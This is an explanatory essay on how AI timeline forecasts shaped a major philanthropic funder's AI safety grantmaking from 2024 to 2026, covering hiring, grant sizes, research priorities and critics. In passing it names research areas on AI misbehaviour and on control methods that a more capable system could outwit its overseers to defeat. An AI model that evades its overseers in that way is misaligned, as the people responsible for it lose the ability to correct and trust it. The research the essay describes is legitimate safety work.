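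The 2026 figure is a projection of what the funder will commit, and grantees won't spend all of it in 2026 because some of the grants run for two or three years. The increase is still very large. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, about as much as in all of 2025, when its giving to all causes was just over $1 billion.

The plan also seems to have grown during the year. In a hiring notice that spring, Coefficient Giving said it expected to allocate around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. By September it expected to allocate more than that to AI alone, and it had already given more than $150 million for biosecurity.

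### Why 2024 was slow

Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared a few months later. Yet Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, judged that spending on technical research in 2024 had been "too slow". He said this was mainly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people and its staff had been disappointed by the results of their earlier technical grants. He thought they had been slow to recognise that better AI was making this research more productive.

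Neither reason is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive. This account is more convincing because Cotra, who made the forecasts, ran the technical grants herself until 2024. If a shorter forecast were enough to raise spending, it should have done so while she was in charge. She then moved to tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider to replace her but didn't find one, and Peter Favaloro took over late in 2024.

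Timelines may have had a less direct influence through Berger, who had worked mostly on global health and well-being at the organisation and was at first sceptical of the AI work. In the 2026 letter he said he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. A chief executive who expects a slowdown may push less hard to fill a vacant post, though Berger didn't say this had happened.

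Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has a different explanation. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response.

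Habryka's dates fit the slow period, but technical research is probably among the less embarrassing things a donor can support, so his explanation may fit other kinds of AI work better. Reputation seems to have affected at least one early grant, which went to MIRI. A participant in the Yudkowsky discussion recalled a write-up in which Open Philanthropy said it had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send.

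### Why spending rose

Berger said that spending in 2024 had been too slow, but called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. He noted that timelines seemed to have shortened, but said a major consideration was whether staff could find good projects that could use the money quickly.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy decided that it could spend more on technical safety research. According to Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, more capable models had made it easier to study safety by experiment, and progress was now limited mainly by money and talent rather than by a shortage of useful research approaches. The technical team published a request for proposals that aimed to give away at least $40 million, and changed how it approved the resulting grants to speed up the process. By the end of the year the team had made more than 200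 grants.

This explanation is hard to separate from timelines, because the same advances that made the experiments possible also led people to expect transformative AI sooner. Comparing AI with other causes helps separate them a little. The funder's total giving grew by more than half in 2025, and its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, almost the same percentage increase as the wider AI total. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, since AI might help people make biological weapons, but some of the growth in AI spending probably came from a general expansion that would have happened anyway.

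In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Staff time was scarce, and helping to start an organisation takes much more of it per dollar than renewing a grant. He preferred to build organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028, even if that meant slower growth in 2026. About six months later, spending was on course to triple.

Berger was already taking short timelines seriously when he gave that warning, so a change in beliefs can't easily explain the whole difference. That spring, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate also led a project to speed up grantmaking. Staff shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, and a typical grant came to need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Grants also got bigger. Most of the grants above $20 million that the funder had ever made for global catastrophic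 risks came in 2026.

Coefficient Giving said in its hiring notice that staff were its main constraint, which makes larger grants important. The average grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year. At $10 million each, it would take 100 grantmakers to reach $1 billion, so the funder needed more people and needed each of them to move more money.

Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, took charge of the AI work in March 2025. She cites both expected new donors and shorter timelines as reasons for the 2026 increase in spending. She attributes her own shorter timelines to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of AI, and doesn't mention a model like Cotra's. But shorter timelines don't explain the whole increase. Oehlsen also thinks most of the funder's AI work would be worth doing even with long timelines,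 and Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants for global health and farm animals at the same time.

### A team for short timelines

The forecasts have had their clearest effect on how the funder organises its staff. Early in 2025 it set a goal of being able to respond faster if transformative AI turned out to be close, and later that year Claire Zabel launched the AI Short Timelines Special Projects team. The team looks for new projects and also carries them out itself, according to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Claire Zabel*. From 2018 to 2024 Zabel ran the team that funds training and career support for people who want to work on catastrophic risks. In March 2026 she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects.

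Since 2016, part of Karnofsky's job had been to ask what to do if only ten, five or three years were left. If most of the expected value of AI grants came from the possibility that AI would arrive early, Open Philanthropy could have justified a dedicated team then, based on a 10% chance. It created one only after many of its staff had come to think short timelines were likely, which suggests that the probability they gave to early arrival affected how much effort they put into preparing for it.

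## Does the funder favour work on current models over longer-horizon work?

When Open Philanthropy expanded its technical grants in 2025, it openly preferred experiments on existing AI models. Some critics think funders neglect slower work, such as basic theory, and at least one blames short timelines. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest technical safety grant to an organisation that specialises in theory, which partly answers the criticism. But that organisation also wants results within a few years.

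### The 2025 request for proposals

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for about $40 million over the following five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), covered 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as its favourites and warned that it would hold proposals in three to a higher standard.

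| Group | Areas | Favourites | Higher bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing safety methods by attacking them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Studying sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models' internal workings visible | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Building trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Seven of the eight favourites consist mostly of experiments on existing language models. The eighth draws more on theory because it is about how to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch.

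Open Philanthropy applied the higher bar to more transparent designs for AI models, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (getting an AI that is far more capable than people to pursue the goals its developers intend). It advised applicants who were choosing between areas to avoid these three.

Open Philanthropy planned to make most grants between $50,000 and $5 million, with a single project typically lasting six months to two years. That is short for basic theory, but it also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories and research organisations, which can last for decades. It encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics before, so the call was partly a way of recruiting researchers. Open Philanthropy said the call was also an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding.

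Open Philanthropy gave two motivations. The first was that AI agents might be able to do most of the work of today's knowledge workers "in just a few years". If companies and governments gave such agents important responsibilities, people would need ways to keep them under control. Researchers could start developing these methods by studying how current models behave at their worst.

The second motivation was superintelligence. Many methods that might control a roughly human-level system work only if the system can't outwit its overseers, so they could fail as AI improves. Open Philanthropy thought that solving this problem would probably take "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

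That is hard to reconcile with discouraging new approaches to superintelligence. One explanation is that a problem can be important even if most proposals for solving it are poor, and completely new approaches are difficult to judge. Open Philanthropy also warned that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not rank areas by objective importance. The stars therefore reflected both what its staff thought mattered and what they could assess.

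The forecast clearly influenced the first motivation. Its influence on the stars is harder to judge, because the funder also thought that better models had made experiments more informative. A grantmaker with a median forecast of 2060 could have started with experiments for that reason. The stars also don't show where the money went, and the funder's published total for 2025 isn't broken down by research area.

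### The case that slower work is neglected

Published criticism of Open Philanthropy on this point is limited. Much of it consists of forum comments, and the longer essays criticise the whole field or funders in general.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised the field in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), which opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would mature into a field with shared methods and make much faster progress, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead".

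To one LessWrong commenter, Open Philanthropy seemed to be counting on future AI systems to help solve alignment, with present-day methods keeping those systems safe enough to use. The commenter argued that academics can make progress on such methods without understanding the deeper problem, and that a funder can easily tell whether they have succeeded. But people who ask an AI to solve alignment need to understand the question well enough to recognise a bad answer, and the commenter thought this would take philosophical and mathematical theory that Open Philanthropy was underfunding.

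This argument doesn't depend on long timelines. If AI systems will be doing alignment research in three years, people need to know how to check that research by then. The commenter explains the neglect by saying that experiments are easier to evaluate, which fits the caveat in the 2025 call.

Oliver Habryka blamed the funder's concern for its reputation. He listed many people and groups that he thought could no longer get its money, including several early theorists and anyone working on intelligence enhancement, though he was unsure about some of the names. He doubted that even Redwood Research could get a grant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. But Redwood is known for work in two of the areas starred in 2025, so its funding is weak evidence of whether theorists could get a grant.

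Some former advocates of slow theoretical work have also given up on it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was close to the centre of AI safety a decade ago. Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate and one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, later said that timelines had become too short for it to have much effect. A funder that stopped supporting agent foundations for that reason would have been agreeing with him.

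### Could smarter people solve the problem?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the most detailed argument that short timelines have misdirected money. His argument concerns human intelligence amplification. He used to work on alignment at MIRI and now seeks funding for amplification projects. He thinks alignment is probably too hard for today's researchers, and that the most promising response is reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to have much more intelligent children.

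In his 2026 essay *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that AGI will arrive before children born through reprogenetics grow up. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But he thinks people have gone from believing that "AGI will probably come soon" to giving the field almost nothing, which he calls a "very mistaken underallocation" of money and talent.

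His calculation starts with a constant yearly chance, h, that AGI arrives. He assumes that AGI causes human extinction unless something has made the world safe first. Suppose that smarter people would make it safe in 50 years, and that more money now would bring this forward to 40. The extra money helps only if AGI would have arrived in between, so the reduction in the risk of extinction is

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

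Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The same formula gives the other two rows.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | Reduction in extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 percentage points |

In this model, a median timeline of seven years isn't a reason to drop a 40-year project altogether, because reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point would be worth a great deal. With a median of three years, though, almost none of the project's value remains.

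The result depends on how much probability a forecast assigns to late dates. Cotra's 2020 forecast put about 30 percentage points between 2052 and 2100, or about six points a decade if spread evenly. Human intelligence amplification would therefore have looked attractive to someone who accepted her forecast and Benson-Tilsen's other assumptions. Those assumptions are demanding. The benefit halves if AGI would be disastrous only half the time, and it shrinks further if smarter people might fail to solve the problem or if more money would save less than ten years.

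The calculation also leaves out what the same money could achieve elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen responds that the field of human intelligence amplification is tiny. He asks whether a reader would rather be the third person working to speed it up or the 3,000th working on AI safety.

Critics mostly object to the delay. A commenter on *New cause area*, another essay about amplification, pointed out that a person born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but Benson-Tilsen thinks developing a method could itself take decades, because nobody has a clear way to do it and each experiment might take months or years. Others worry that more intelligent people would build AGI sooner. Benson-Tilsen says his essay argues for one side and leaves out the ways amplification could increase the risk.

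He also doubts that anyone should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. He thinks that current models get most of their abilities from imitating human work, and that AI will do little to speed up the most important research. The claim about research has looked weaker since METR's assessment of Anthropic.

It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving rejected this work because of its AI timelines. Benson-Tilsen says funders have told him several times that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter, but he doesn't name them. Writing as TsviBT, he said he had messaged a couple of people about whether Coefficient Giving would want a grantmaker for the area and had received no reply. Another possible explanation, unrelated to AI, is that Good Ventures decided in 2024 that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

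Researchers may also be able to get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate funder. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen invited those with relevant projects to get in touch about its grant round.

### Training people who can start soon

Open Philanthropy has funded one kind of longer-horizon work, building the field's capacity, from the beginning. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2015 the field was so new that few interventions were obviously good. Open Philanthropy therefore supported academic research, new institutions and training, and gave its grantees a lot of freedom. In 2025 it still treated capacity building as one of the three main parts of its AI strategy, alongside tracking what AI systems can do and developing safeguards.

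Its best-known success is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. MATS began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admitting 4% to 7% of applicants, and reporting that more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

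A funder convinced in 2019 that transformative AI was three years away would have had little reason to pay for a summer school for beginners. Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, and he disclosed that his wife works there. To know how well such grants do on average, one would also need to see the small grants from the same years that failed.

Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team's surveys and conversations show such work has had large effects on people now in the field. Her team chose many of the grants for this work, so outside evidence would be more persuasive. A commenter on the essay suggested that short timelines might favour direct work over training, but also that if much more money is about to reach AI safety, the field will need to train people quickly to use it.

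Training may also produce results sooner than it used to. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024, runs a large research training programme and supports university groups. It once worried that helping people early in their careers would come too late if timelines were short, and considered redirecting much of its work. At the time, it estimated that its best participants took one to three years to start having an impact. Kairos (2026) now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and are more willing to leave university or a well-paid job.

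These are Kairos's own estimates and cover only the people it considers most promising, such as the top tenth of those in its research programme, but they still make training much easier to justify if only a few years remain. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, which Kairos describes as one of the funder's largest commitments to field-building in AI safety. The grant would be strong evidence that the funder doesn't neglect longer-horizon work if all training counted as such, but training that produces results within nine months also fits a short timeline.

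### Theory in a hurry

Coefficient Giving's largest technical grant went to Resolution, a non-profit that does theoretical research. It was founded in June 2026 and is led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution is looking for reasons to believe that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. Its researchers hope to prove mathematical results about training methods under simplifying assumptions, then run experiments to see how far those results apply to real systems. The subjects it is considering include agent foundations.

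Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quoted Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". If Resolution receives the full amount, the grant will exceed the funder's total giving to technical safety research in 2025.

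It would be hard to argue after July 2026 that Coefficient Giving won't pay for theory. The criticism that it neglected theory before then looks stronger. Resolution justified its creation partly by observing that no large organisation in AI alignment focused on theory, and Open Philanthropy had by then been funding the field for more than a decade. A lack of suitable people to fund may explain that gap.

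The grant is weaker evidence against the charge that the funder neglects slow work. Irving and his colleagues think superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, and they discuss how hard it will be to affect the most advanced AI systems within two or three years. They plan to speed up the research by having AI systems do much of it. They thought this might work because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and an AI model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

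Theory is useful here partly because it makes AI's research easier to check. A model can produce far more than people have time to read, and much of it may be wrong. A proof is easier to trust than a plausible argument, and experiments can then show whether the theorem applies to a real system. This partly answers the LessWrong commenter's worry about asking AI to solve a problem that people don't understand. But Irving and his colleagues admit that choosing the right theorem still takes judgment that current models lack, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

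Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring. It warned that it might make things harder for them, because it will compete for experienced researchers who could otherwise start new groups.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose scientific director will be Jacob Tsimerman, also relies on people who already have the necessary training. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it would bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people developing the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. The institute wants to develop rigorous ways to measure AI's risks, which could take a long time, but retraining a professor is much faster than training a new mathematician.

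Resolution and Tsimerman's institute fit Coefficient Giving's claim that its thematic teams hedge across timelines, since good theory would still be valuable if advanced AI were 30 years away. But a funder that expected a 30-year timeline might spend more on doctoral students or on theorists working without a deadline. Outsiders can't tell how large the hedge is without figures for how much money goes to each kind of work.

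### Looking for founders instead of applicants

Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's AI governance work, gave the most direct account of how timelines changed what staff do. He wrote in May 2026 that his colleagues had put more effort into creating new organisations as their timelines shortened. They decide which organisations are missing, recruit founders and help them start. They had closed a request for proposals to free up staff for this work.

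Muehlhauser meant the AI governance call, which was separate from the 2025 technical call. Coefficient Giving closed it on January 25, 2026, so that staff could spend more time identifying and filling critical gaps, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The call had invited policy research, legal analysis and training programmes, among other things, from applicants anywhere in the world.

Closing the open call could worsen the neglect that critics describe, because an open call lets people propose ideas the staff haven't thought of, whereas a search for founders starts with the staff's own ideas about what is missing. Muehlhauser's examples were a credible scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor AI systems or verify agreements, and more specialist auditors. All could be useful within a few years.

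On the other hand, he said staff made the change partly because they had not received good applications to fill many of the gaps they saw. If staff had only wanted to move money quickly, renewing existing grants would have been easier. A new organisation may also still be working long after the problem it was founded to solve.

Open calls don't guarantee a fair hearing for unusual ideas either. Julian Hazell, who left the governance team in early 2026, recalled that promising proposals were often delayed too long or turned down because nobody had time to assess them properly. Having so few staff puts proposals that take months to understand at a disadvantage, whatever the funder believes about timelines.
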